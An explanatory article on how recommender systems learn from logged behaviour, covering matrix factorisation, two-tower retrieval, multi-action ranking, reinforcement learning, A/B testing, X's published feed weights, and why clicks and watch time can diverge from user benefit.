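# How Recommender Systems Are Trained, and How Reinforcement Learning Chooses What to Show

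## What a recommender system does and what it learns from

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items, out of a very large stock, to show each user of a website or app. Recommenders choose the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in a social media feed, and the products an online shop suggests beside the one a customer is looking at. The stock is usually far too big to browse. YouTube said in April 2025 that it had more than 20 billion uploaded videos, with over 20 million more arriving every day. Nobody could write rules for which items suit which users, so a recommender learns this from records of what users did with earlier recommendations.

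### A short-video app

Suppose an app has 10 million users and about 20 million short videos. When one of the users, Ana, opens it, the app has a fraction of a second to choose a few videos for her.

Each video is an *item*, which is anything a system can recommend, such as a post, song or product. The app opens on a grid of six thumbnails. These six form a *slate*, the set of items on one page or screen. Each showing of one item to one user is an *impression*, so the app has now made six impressions. Ana taps a cooking clip, which fills the screen and plays. When she swipes, another video starts automatically. She watches the cooking clip to the end, skips a football clip after two seconds, and presses "like" on a clip of a dog.

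The like is *explicit feedback* because Ana used a button meant for stating an opinion. A star rating or a survey answer would be explicit too. The tap, the full view and the quick skip are *implicit feedback*, behaviour that the app records without asking her. *Engagement* is the total behaviour, of both kinds, that a platform counts as use, including clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. High engagement means that Ana was active, but not necessarily that she was glad of the half hour.

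The most informative user behaviour depends on the screen layout. Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video apps, has both a grid and a full-screen feed. *KuaiRand* (2022), a public dataset drawn from the app, describes both. On the grid, users scroll until a video appeals to them and then tap it, so the click is the critical signal. In the full-screen feed, the next video plays automatically, so viewing time becomes the critical signal.

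### How little of the catalogue one user sees

Ana's app has the proportions of a real one. In *VK-LSVD*, Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released six months of logs from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. The logs cover 10 million users, 19.6 million videos and 40.8 billion exposures, where an exposure is one user being shown one video. The average user saw about 4,077 different videos, which is 0.0208% of the catalogue, or one video in 4,800. At the dataset's average of 21 seconds per video, watching the whole catalogue would take 13 years of continuous viewing. Most users saw fewer videos than the average, because a small group of heavy viewers accounts for most of the activity.

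Users rate videos much less often than they watch them. Over the same six months, the average VK user pressed "like" 117 times and "dislike" 1.2 times, or roughly one like per 35 videos and one dislike per 3,400. The log recorded a watch time for every exposure.

Even when users did give explicit signals, these were often of little use. YouTube used to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and its blog post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of videos had five, because people rated what they loved and ignored the rest. In its coverage of YouTube's later switch to thumbs up and thumbs down, eWeek cited the company's figure that more than 90% of videos had five stars, with most of the others at one.

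Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, explain that YouTube trained its model on watches, with a completed video as a positive example, even though it also had thumbs and surveys. It used watches because there were orders of magnitude more of them, enough to cover obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated. Netflix made a similar change when it moved from DVDs to streaming. A star rating had been its main evidence that a customer had watched a DVD, but streaming let it record every viewing. Netflix now lists the time of day, the device and how long a member watched a title among its inputs.

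### From like-minded readers to neural networks

The oldest method still in use predicts what a person will like from other people's opinions. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, built a recommender for Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards whose readers complained that too few of the articles were worth reading. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. A server compared their past ratings, then predicted a reader's score for a new article from the ratings of those who had agreed with her before. This is *collaborative filtering*, or "people like you chose this". It needs no information about what an article contains, but it cannot predict scores for an article that no one has rated yet, which is called the *cold-start problem*. GroupLens also recorded how many seconds each reader spent on an article, but its servers did not yet use the number.

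The second step belongs to the years of the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could cut the error of its rating predictions by 10%, and released more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 customers of some 17,000 films. (That table is about 1.2% full, some 57 times as dense as VK's.) A team that included Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky took the prize in 2009. Shortly before, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, had set out the approach that dominated the contest. *Matrix factorisation* gives each user *u* a list of numbers *p*ᵤ and each item *i* a list *q*ᵢ of the same length, and predicts the rating as their dot product:

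predicted rating of item *i* by user *u* = *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ

A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Suppose the first number stands for food and the second for sport, and Ana's list is (0.9, −0.5). A cooking clip at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 for her. A football clip at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36, so the cooking clip goes first.

Nobody types these numbers in or decides what they mean. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts both sets of lists to minimise

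Σ (*r*ᵤᵢ − *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ)² + λ(‖*q*ᵢ‖² + ‖*p*ᵤ‖²)

where the sum runs over the known ratings *r*ᵤᵢ. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large numbers, with λ setting how heavily, so that the model does not simply memorise the ratings it has. Working versions also add an average for each user and each item, since some people rate harshly and some films please nearly everyone. Lists of this kind are *embeddings*: numbers that stand for a user or an item, learned so that matching users and items lie close together.

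Users can express dislike through ratings, but their behaviour mostly doesn't reveal it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky describe this problem in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, where they built a recommender for television. A viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and a viewer whose television is tuned to a channel may be asleep. They split each observation into two parts: a guess at preference, which is 1 if the viewer watched any of the show and 0 if not, and a confidence weight, 1 + α*r*, where *r* is the amount watched. An α of 40 worked well. With that value, a viewer who saw 70% of a show is treated as liking it with weight 29, and a viewer who never started it is treated as not liking it with weight 1. The model fits all pairs of user and item, including pairs with no recorded viewing.

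Poslavsky and colleagues tested a factor model of this kind on a small sample of VK's logs, counting any watch over ten seconds as a positive. They compared it with a list of the most popular videos, scoring both on later weeks with a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right videos are near the top. The popular list scored 0.002. The factor model scored 0.026, which is low in absolute terms but still about eleven times better. They also trained embeddings on likes, dislikes and comment openings, with no information about who had made each video. Pairs of videos by the same author still had a similarity of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

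Netflix concluded that the last gains in the winning entry did not justify the engineering needed to run it, and by then the company had shifted its focus beyond predicting star ratings.

The third step was neural networks trained on behaviour logs, and YouTube's 2016 system is usually cited as the landmark. Basic matrix factorisation stores a fixed list of numbers for each user. In the system that Covington and Adams describe, a network instead computes a new embedding for the user from her history and current context, and it learns to pick out the video she watched from among the others. If Ana watches three baking clips tonight, her embedding can shift before the next training run. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) adds a further step, models that generate recommendations the way a language model generates text.

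### Predicting and choosing

All of these methods are *supervised learning*. The model trains on past cases whose outcomes are in the log and learns to predict the outcomes of new ones, such as whether Ana will finish a video or save it for later. The app then mechanically sorts the videos by the prediction and shows the top few. Training takes no account of what happens after this last step.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the rule that the system uses to choose items. This rule, called the *policy*, usually gives each item a probability of being picked, based on what the system knows about the user. After each pick, the system receives a *reward*, a number such as 1 for a save or the minutes watched. Training shifts the policy towards picks that bring more reward, normally including later rewards. A supervised recommender also has a policy, which is to show whatever scores highest, but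 training doesn't adjust that rule based on its consequences.

In a made-up example, Ana has a 10% chance of saving video A and an 8% chance of saving video B. She stays for another video 30% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B, and she has an 8% chance of saving any next video she watches. A supervised ranker that predicts saves shows A. Over two videos, though, showing A first gives 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.124 expected saves and showing B first gives 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.152, so a policy trained on the total shows B.

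In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this comparison on a live video service. They work at Pinterest, where people save images and videos to personal boards. One version ranked videos by the predicted chance of an immediate save. The other ranked them by the predicted total of saves over the rest of the session, giving later saves less weight. In a test on 40 million users, the second version raised saves by 3.69%, videos watched by 8.85%, and views of at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

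This is good evidence that looking ahead within a session changes what people do. It is weaker evidence about recommenders in general, because the system used for comparison ranked by saves alone, and a ranker that combined several predictions might have narrowed the gap. The largest gain was in long views, even though neither version was designed to increase them. A policy rewarded for keeping the session going will tend to increase viewing along with saves. Ben Ayed and colleagues call the result "user satisfaction", but they measured engagement.

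### How a platform decides what to launch

The Pinterest comparison was an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with the rest. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define the effect as the average of some metric among users with the new version minus its average among users with the old one. If Ana's half of the users, who have the new version, watch an average of 40.6 minutes a day and the other half watch 40.0, the effect is 0.6 minutes, or 1.5%. Analysts then use statistics to judge whether chance alone could have produced a gap that size. A test with 100,000 users over two weeks may detect a 1% change in one metric but only changes of 3% or more in another.

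Random assignment makes the difference trustworthy. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This happens because heavy users run into more errors and are also the least likely to cancel, not because errors keep people loyal. A recommender's logs contain many such misleading correlations, and splitting users at random puts roughly equal shares of heavy users in both groups.

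Platforms have two more reasons to require a live test. The first is that their own staff often misjudge which ideas will work. At Microsoft, only a third of the ideas tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. The second is that scores on old data don't reliably predict online results. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated worlds and found that offline and online scores rose together, but that further offline gains brought smaller and smaller online gains. The link can be even weaker with real users, and *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, lists the weak or missing correlation between offline and online results as an open problem. So companies use old data to narrow down the candidates and A/B tests to make the final choice. Netflix describes its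 approach as asking members, through online experiments, which of several versions resonates with them.

What a test on members shows depends on the metric. Kohavi and Longbotham want each organisation to choose a single deciding metric in advance that changes within about two weeks and still predicts long-term success, though they admit that finding one is the hard part. If a search engine is judged by its number of queries, it can look better for a while after getting worse, because people have to search more to find what they came for. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend counting how often people come back instead.

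### The loop

With these pieces in place, the life of Ana's app fits on one line:

**show → record → train → show again**

The app shows Ana six thumbnails and records what she does with them. Engineers train a new model on her log and everyone else's, and if it performs better than the current model in an A/B test, it goes live and selects her next six. The logs cover only what earlier versions showed, so Ana's has no entry for nearly all of the 20 million videos. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) reports that at YouTube, new logs arrived every few hours and came from several recommenders at once, most of which the team did not control.

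## From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

When Ana watches the cooking clip to the end, the app writes that to its log, and the entry later helps to train the models that choose her next videos. Most large platforms choose in stages. *Retrieval* cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands of candidates, *ranking* scores each candidate, and a set of rules adjusts the order before the page goes out. The reason for the split is time: a large network can examine a thousand videos in a fraction of a second, but not 20 million. (Some newer systems replace the whole cascade with a single generative model.)

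The most detailed public example is the code behind the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter. X publishes it in a repository owned by its affiliated AI company, xAI, and the main document is *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The first version came out on 20 January 2026, and larger releases followed in May and August. The repository has little on how X trains its models, so YouTube's 2016 system is still the better guide to training.

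### One entry in the log

The app records each impression in two parts. When it shows Ana the grid of six thumbnails, it logs who she is, which videos it showed, their positions, and which model chose them. It logs her actions over the following minutes, and a separate job joins the two parts. The joined record for the cooking clip might contain these values: tapped 1, finished 1, liked 0, reported 0, seconds watched 40. The thumbnails she ignored also get records, with zeros for all five values.

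These outcomes are the *labels*, which the model learns to predict. It predicts them from inputs called *features*, such as Ana's recent history, the time of day and the clip's length. Engineers have to decide how long to wait for labels. If the job closes the record after ten minutes and Ana comments after an hour, the label will wrongly be "no comment". If it waits a day, the newest training data will always be at least a day old.

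Each feature must have the value it had at the moment of the impression. If the job looked up the clip's like count a day later, the count would include likes that came after Ana's view, and the model would learn to rely on information it won't have when choosing what to show. Covington and colleagues avoided a similar leak at YouTube by training the model to predict one watch from a user's history using only what that user had done before it. They also took the same number of examples from every user so that a small group of heavy viewers would not dominate training.

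X relies almost entirely on the user's history. *Phoenix*, the document on its retrieval and ranking models, describes the input as the user, the posts she recently acted on, their authors, and what she did with each post. The small public version of the model takes 127 past posts. X's engineers write that they have removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning any quantity a person devised and coded, such as "share of cooking posts among the last 50 views".

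### Retrieval

The usual retrieval model has two networks, or *towers*. The user tower turns Ana's features into an embedding *u*, and the item tower turns each video's features into an embedding *v*ᵢ of the same length. Their dot product, *u* · *v*ᵢ, measures how well the video matches Ana, as in matrix factorisation.

Keeping the towers separate saves most of the computation, because the app can compute all 20 million video embeddings in advance. When Ana opens the app, only the user tower has to run, and only once. However, neither tower takes both Ana and a video as input, so neither can directly use facts about the pair, such as how many of the video creator's cooking clips she finished this week. The ranker uses those facts later.

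Training treats retrieval as a multiple-choice question with 20 million answers: given her history, which video did Ana watch next? A *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*i* | Ana) = exp(*u* · *v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u* · *v*ⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole catalogue. The loss is −log P for the cooking clip she watched, so training raises that clip's score and lowers the others. Covington and Adams set up YouTube's retrieval this way.

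Computing the denominator would take 20 million dot products for a single log entry. *Sampled softmax* replaces the full catalogue with the watched video and a random sample of others, known as *negatives*. Suppose the cooking clip scores 3 and three negatives score 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 1.0 and 0.4, so the cooking clip's probability is 20.1 / 24.2 = 0.83. Training then pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its probability (0.11, 0.04 and 0.02), so the negative most easily mistaken for a match moves most. YouTube used several thousand negatives per example, which Covington and Adams reported was more than 100 times faster than the full softmax.

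The videos that other users in the same training batch watched can serve as negatives, which takes little extra compute because the item tower has already processed them. But popular videos then appear as negatives far too often, and the model would learn to score them lower for being popular. The standard correction subtracts log *q*ⱼ from each score during training, where *q*ⱼ is the chance of drawing video *j*. This divides the video's exponentiated score by *q*ⱼ, so a video drawn 100 times as often as another counts a hundredth as much each time.

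Engineers can also use the thumbnails that Ana saw and ignored. These are harder negatives, because an earlier model had already selected them for her. But a retrieval model trained with only these negatives would do badly. It would learn to tell a good cooking clip from a slightly worse one, but not to exclude videos like tractor repairs in a language she doesn't speak, because no earlier model showed her any.

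After training, the app must find the video embeddings with the highest dot products with *u*. An exact search compares *u* with all 20 million. *Approximate nearest-neighbour search* is faster but misses a few of the best matches. One common method sorts the embeddings into clusters beforehand. With 4,000 clusters of about 5,000 videos each, the app compares *u* with the 4,000 cluster centres and then searches only the best 20 clusters. That takes about 104,000 comparisons, roughly 190 times fewer. The misses seem to matter little, since Covington et al. found that their live results hardly depended on which search algorithm they used.

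X draws on two main sources of posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows, with no learned search. Phoenix retrieval is a two-tower model that searches everyone else's posts. Its user tower is a *transformer*, the kind of network behind language models, and processes the user's history of likes, replies and other actions. The public demonstration searches about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window and passes 200 of them to the ranker.

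A single topic can produce half a million posts in six hours, so X would struggle to keep a separate trained embedding for each one. Instead, it uses hash functions to compute row numbers from each post's ID. In the public version, each post maps to two rows in a million-row table. Many posts share one row with another post, but any two posts have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of sharing both.

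### Ranking

With so few candidates left, the ranker can afford to consider each one together with Ana's history. Most current rankers predict many actions at once. A shared network processes the user and the candidate, and at the end a separate output gives the probability of each action. Training compares these outputs with the labels by *cross-entropy*:

loss = −Σₐ [*y*ₐ log *p*ₐ + (1 − *y*ₐ) log(1 − *p*ₐ)]

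For each action *a*, *y*ₐ is 1 if the user did it and 0 if not, and *p*ₐ is the predicted probability. Say the ranker had given the cooking clip a 30% chance of a tap, 20% of a full view, 5% of a like and 0.1% of a report. Ana tapped and finished it and did nothing else. The four terms are 1.20, 1.61, 0.05 and 0.001. The full view was the least expected outcome, so it leads to the largest correction, and the absence of a report leads to almost none.

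Sharing a network helps most with rare actions, such as reports. A model trained only on reports would have very few positive examples, but the shared layers also learn from millions of taps and views.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that among impressions with a predicted 5% chance of a like, about 5% do get one. Calibration matters when the system adds several predictions together. A ranker with only one output could work without it, since sorting depends only on which number is larger.

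X's ranker is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model released by xAI. Its input is a sequence containing the user, her history and a group of candidate posts. In a transformer, each entry normally draws on the others through a mechanism called *attention*. X blocks attention between candidates, so each post can draw on the user, her history and itself, but not on the other candidates. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which other posts are in the group, and X can store and reuse it. But the ranker also can't account for similarity between candidates, such as two posts that tell the same joke.

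The May 2026 version of *X For You Feed Algorithm* lists fifteen predicted actions. Eleven count in a post's favour, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, following the author and lingering on the post. The other four are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system combines them into one number:

final score = Σₐ *w*ₐ × P(*a*)

X's staff set the weights *w*ₐ in a configuration file, giving positive weights to actions such as liking and negative weights to actions such as blocking. In doing so, they decide what the feed should be optimized for. Whether clicks and similar actions are good targets is a separate question.

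The working values appeared only in August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. It also counts about sixty predictions in that code, including how many seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

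One weight depends on who wrote the post. In July 2026 X began to favour posts from *mutuals*, people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought this change should not have been necessary. In the August code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual. Suppose Ana also uses X, and either of two posts could appear at the top of her feed. One is a friend's question about where to eat in Lisbon. The other is a chart from a news account that she follows but that doesn't follow her. This table uses the weights from the August code and invented probabilities.

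| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's question | News chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| **Score with reply weight 5** | | **0.217** | **0.403** |
| **Score with reply weight 20 for the friend** | | **0.667** | **0.403** |

At the ordinary weight, the chart ranks first. With the boost, Ana's expected reply to her friend's post contributes 0.60 instead of 0.15, and the order reverses. The order changes at a reply weight of about 11.2. Nobody has retrained the model, and its predictions about Ana are the same. The boost would add very little to the score of a friend's post that she is unlikely to answer.

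The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes the post has already received. Many people missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight of 234 is 468 times the like weight of 0.5. In the table, a 0.01% chance of a report takes 0.023 points off the friend's post, a little less than half of the 0.05 points that its 10% chance of a like adds.

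### How YouTube ranked by watch time

YouTube's 2016 ranker had a single output, so it needed no such weights. It ranked videos by expected watch time per impression. Ranking by the chance of a click had favoured deceptive videos that people opened and soon abandoned, as *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains.

Covington and Adams did this by changing how much each training example counts. They trained the model to predict clicks with *logistic regression*, which uses the cross-entropy above with one action. But they weighted each clicked impression by the number of seconds the user watched, so a 300-second view counted 300 times. An unclicked impression counted once.

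Logistic regression computes a score *s* from the features and sets the odds of a click, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal to *e*ˢ. Take *N* impressions that all look the same to the model. Of these, *k* led to a click, with watch times *T*₁ to *T*ₖ. The weighted loss is

−(Σ *T*ᵢ) log *p* − (*N* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when (Σ *T*ᵢ) / *p* = (*N* − *k*) / (1 − *p*). Rearranging gives

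*e*ˢ = *p* / (1 − *p*) = Σ *T*ᵢ / (*N* − *k*)

The average watch time per impression, E[*T*], is Σ *T*ᵢ / *N*. If *P* = *k* / *N* is the click rate, the learned odds equal E[*T*] / (1 − *P*), which is close to E[*T*] when clicks are rare. So at serving time YouTube could compute *e*ˢ and use it as an estimate of expected watch time in seconds.

With 1,000 impressions and 20 clicks averaging 300 seconds, the true average watch time per impression is 6.00 seconds, and the model learns 6,000 / 980 = 6.12. This 2% error is harmless, but the error grows with the click rate. If half of users click one video and watch for 40 seconds, and a tenth click another and watch for 300, the true averages are 20 and 30 seconds. The model learns 40 and 33.3, so it wrongly ranks the first video higher.

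Click rates that high are unlikely on a page full of thumbnails. In a full-screen feed where every video starts automatically, almost every impression would count as a click, and the method would fail. Also counting each clicked impression once as unclicked would fix this, because it would make the denominator *N*.

Covington and Adams tested the weighting on held-out pairs of videos, one clicked and one unclicked, from the same page. They measured error as the share of watch time that belonged to clicked videos the model had scored below the unclicked video in the pair. The error was 34.6% for their largest network and 41.6% for a model with no hidden layers. Training the largest network with equal weights for clicked and unclicked examples raised the error by 4.1%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the weighting.

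Later systems have tried to predict watch time directly. Tubi, a streaming service, replaced weighted click prediction with Tweedie regression, a statistical model suited to data with many zeros and a few very large values. According to Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems*, revenue rose by 0.4% and watch time by 0.15%, while people started titles slightly less often.

### Re-ranking, serving and retraining

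Sorting by score alone can produce a poor page. If one author has posted eight times this morning and Ana likes all the posts, the posts may take the top eight places. *Re-ranking* adjusts the page as a whole, and at X it consists mostly of hand-written rules.

In the August code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ for an author's *n*th post. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. If the news chart had come from an account she does not follow, its score would have dropped from 0.403 to 0.302.

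Multipliers like these have the opposite effect on negative scores. For example, 75% of −0.4 is −0.3, which is higher. X avoids this by first mapping all negative scores to a narrow band just above zero. Another rule can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. Without such a rule, a newcomer's post might never collect the reactions the model needs to evaluate it.

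A final step compares posts with each other, which the ranker cannot do. X uses a *determinantal point process*, a method for choosing sets of items that are individually good and different from one another. In its textbook form, two posts with qualities *a* and *b* and similarity *s* get a joint value of *a*²*b*²(1 − *s*²). Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 therefore keep 19% of the value they would have at a similarity of 0, while a pair at 0.1 keeps 99%. X applies its version to roughly the top 150 posts, with a setting that balances score against variety.

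The system starts with a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. It selects 15 extra because X checks for spam, violence and deleted posts after ranking and expects to remove some. These checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so X can drop a post from one user's feed and still show it to the author's followers. X also stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. If Ana refreshes within that time, she usually gets a page from the same pool, which is possible only because each score doesn't depend on the other candidates.

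The system adds Ana's next actions to her history, so they can change her next fresh page before the model is retrained. They affect what the model shows other people only after it trains on them. X trains its production version of Phoenix continuously on live data, which helps the model keep up with the news and shortens the time between a recommendation and its effect on the next model.

### What X has published and what it has withheld

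Twitter had published an earlier version of its algorithm in 2023. It also multiplied predicted actions by weights and added up the results, but the main code set every weight to 0 by default. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* traces the real values to a second repository, which held the code for training the models. PostEverywhere, which sells post-scheduling tools, lists these values on its website. The highest was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engages with.

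| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for a mutual's original post) |
| "Not interested" and similar | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X's code weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like in 2023, and the August code weights it ten times as heavily. The two sets of weights multiply the outputs of different models, and the newer model spreads its score over many more actions, so the drop may not mean that X now values conversation less.

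The main technical change is in how the system makes predictions. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* contrasts the previous system's manual rules and older models with the single transformer that has largely replaced them. Twitter also used a smaller "light ranker" to thin out candidates before the main one, but the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale could not find this stage in the 2026 code. X's engineers describe the new system as free of hand-made features and most hand-written rules. That fairly describes how X predicts what a user will do, but how X then uses those predictions still depends on dozens of numbers that people chose.

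The releases have been irregular. In January Elon Musk, who owns X, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the next large one came in mid-May. Researchers told Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the January code was of little use for understanding how X works. In July Musk promised to open the whole codebase. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) pointed out that his earlier offers had fallen short.

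The May release added a small trained model that anyone can run. X describes it in one document as having four layers and embeddings of length 128, but in another as having two layers and embeddings of length 256. The August release added the weights and the filtering rules. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists what X had not released by then, including the trained production model, the advertising auction, the instructions for the AI that classifies posts, and several cut-off values, which X had replaced with 9.99.

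The absence of the model matters most for outside scrutiny. Anyone can now calculate a post's score from its predicted actions, as in the Lisbon example, but only X can produce its production model's predictions for a real user. If that model consistently predicted more replies to one party's politicians than to another's, outsiders couldn't detect this from the published weights. Messing made a similar complaint in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* about the 2023 code, which he called highly redacted.

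The weights also change often. In early December 2026, Mick, who goes through each release with Claude, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" was −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. He concluded that the action now lowers a post's score more. That is true compared with the previous week, but the weight of a like had also risen since August, to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to 79.

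Publishing the weights gives people a reason to game them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* raised that risk in 2023. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its code includes a rule that ignores the predicted replies to such posts. Mick thinks the rule is active but could not confirm this, because the public code does not include the setting that turns it on.

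### Why offline accuracy and live results can disagree

A model that scores better on held-out log entries often does no better in an A/B test. On YouTube, for example, a user who has just searched for Taylor Swift will probably watch a video from the search results next, so a model that knows about the search can predict that video very well. But Covington and Adams explain that a home page that repeats a user's last search performs very badly. They withheld the order of users' searches from the model, which improved its recommendations even though it made the next video harder to predict.

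The model had learned to predict what people do anyway, but a recommender is useful when it changes what they find. Offline scoring can't easily separate these, because the log has outcomes only for videos that people came across. If a new retrieval model suggests an obscure baking channel that Ana would love, the test counts it as a miss because she never watched it. Videos near the top also get more taps simply because of their position, which adds a further distortion.

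A model can also get better at predicting each action separately and still make the feed worse. Engineers often measure how reliably a model scores posts that got a reply above posts that did not. Doubling every predicted reply probability doesn't change that measure, because the posts stay in the same order, but it affects the final score exactly as doubling the reply weight would. In the Lisbon example, a modest overestimate of replies could put the friend's question first or last, depending on the other posts available.

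Some of the disagreement comes from the other stages of the pipeline. A new retrieval model passes its candidates to a ranker that was trained on the old model's candidates and may score unfamiliar ones badly. Rules that enforce variety can then undo part of any remaining gain.

The A/B test can understate what the new version contributes when both versions retrain on the same log. Suppose the new version shows Ana's half of the users many more videos from unknown authors, and their responses show which ones people enjoy. Those responses enter the shared log, so the old version learns from them too, and the gap between the two groups shrinks. Engineers can prevent this by training each version only on its own users' data, but each model then has less data to learn from.

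## What clicks and watch time measure

A recommender trained on Ana's taps and viewing time gets better at predicting them. Whether it also benefits her depends on how taps and viewing time relate to things the log doesn't record.

*Behaviour* is what a user does. *Enjoyment* is how she feels at the time. *Endorsement* is whether, on reflection, she is glad she watched and wants more of the same. *Benefit* is whether watching left her better off, and she can be wrong about that.

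For the cooking clip that Ana watched to the end, all four probably agree. In these invented cases they don't:

| Case | Behaviour | Enjoyed? | Endorsed? | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait that she leaves at once | 1 tap, 8 seconds | No | No | None |
| A video left playing while she sleeps | 40 minutes | No | No | None |
| An argument she regrets joining | 12 comments, 30 minutes | Partly | No | Probably harm |
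| A dull video about tax returns | 9 minutes, no like | No | Yes | A correct tax return |
| A lively video about an unsafe diet | 12 minutes, a like | Yes | Yes | Harm |

*Clickbait* is a title or thumbnail that wins taps by promising something the video doesn't deliver. A recommender that counts taps scores it as a success. Counting minutes watched favors a video that kept playing after the viewer fell asleep, and counting comments favors a video that started an argument. A useful video about taxes might not rank first on any of these measures.

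People who took part in research by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, described watching "guilty pleasures", falling for clickbait and clicking on a hugely popular video by accident. They didn't want any of this to shape their later recommendations.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube chose its suggested videos to drive views. In a post explaining the change, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not anyone kept watching. In March 2012 it began choosing suggested videos to increase watch time, and Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported the same switch for search some months later. The new target was the time a viewer would spend on the next video and on the ones after it.

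The company summed up the result as "less clicking, more watching". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) adds that clicks fell in the short term, while more users kept coming back in the long term. The paper grew out of a workshop where staff from seven platforms shared what they knew about ranking.

The change addressed clickbait, because a video abandoned after eight seconds now earned eight seconds of credit instead of a full view. But a video that played while the viewer slept still earned credit for all the time it ran. The change also increased the reward for anything that holds attention, whatever the reason. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube was then working on a new metric called "quality watch time".

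Outsiders can't easily check that charge, but one of YouTube's own experiments partly supports it. The company lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. So the videos did increase viewing at first but seem to have reduced it over a longer period, which a three-week test would have missed.

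### Why watch time favours long videos

Video length also distorts watch time. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after a minute has watched for longer than someone who finished a 40-second clip. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, plotted more than 20 billion samples from Kuaishou and found that watch time rose with video length. Over 11 months, the app's impressions also shifted towards longer videos. They attribute this shift to the goal of maximising watch time. Long videos accumulate more watch time, so the system shows more of them, and they then dominate the next model's training data. The shift alone doesn't prove this, because creators may also have uploaded more long videos.

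Dividing watch time by video length would overcorrect, since short videos are easier to finish. In 2012, YouTube described some creators who shortened their videos to raise the share watched and others who padded them to collect minutes. A YouTube user later asked Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer there, whether watching half of a five-minute video was better or worse than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. The longer video has more minutes watched, but the viewer saw a larger share of the shorter one. Goodrow sensibly replied that it depends on which one the viewer is likely to find more satisfying (Tubefilter, 2021), but neither measure shows that.

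To correct watch-time predictions for video length, Zhan and colleagues at Kuaishou grouped views by video length, converted each watch time to its percentile within its group, and trained a model to predict the percentile. They kept watch time as the goal and converted the prediction back into seconds at serving time, so a long video still scores higher than an equally appealing short one.

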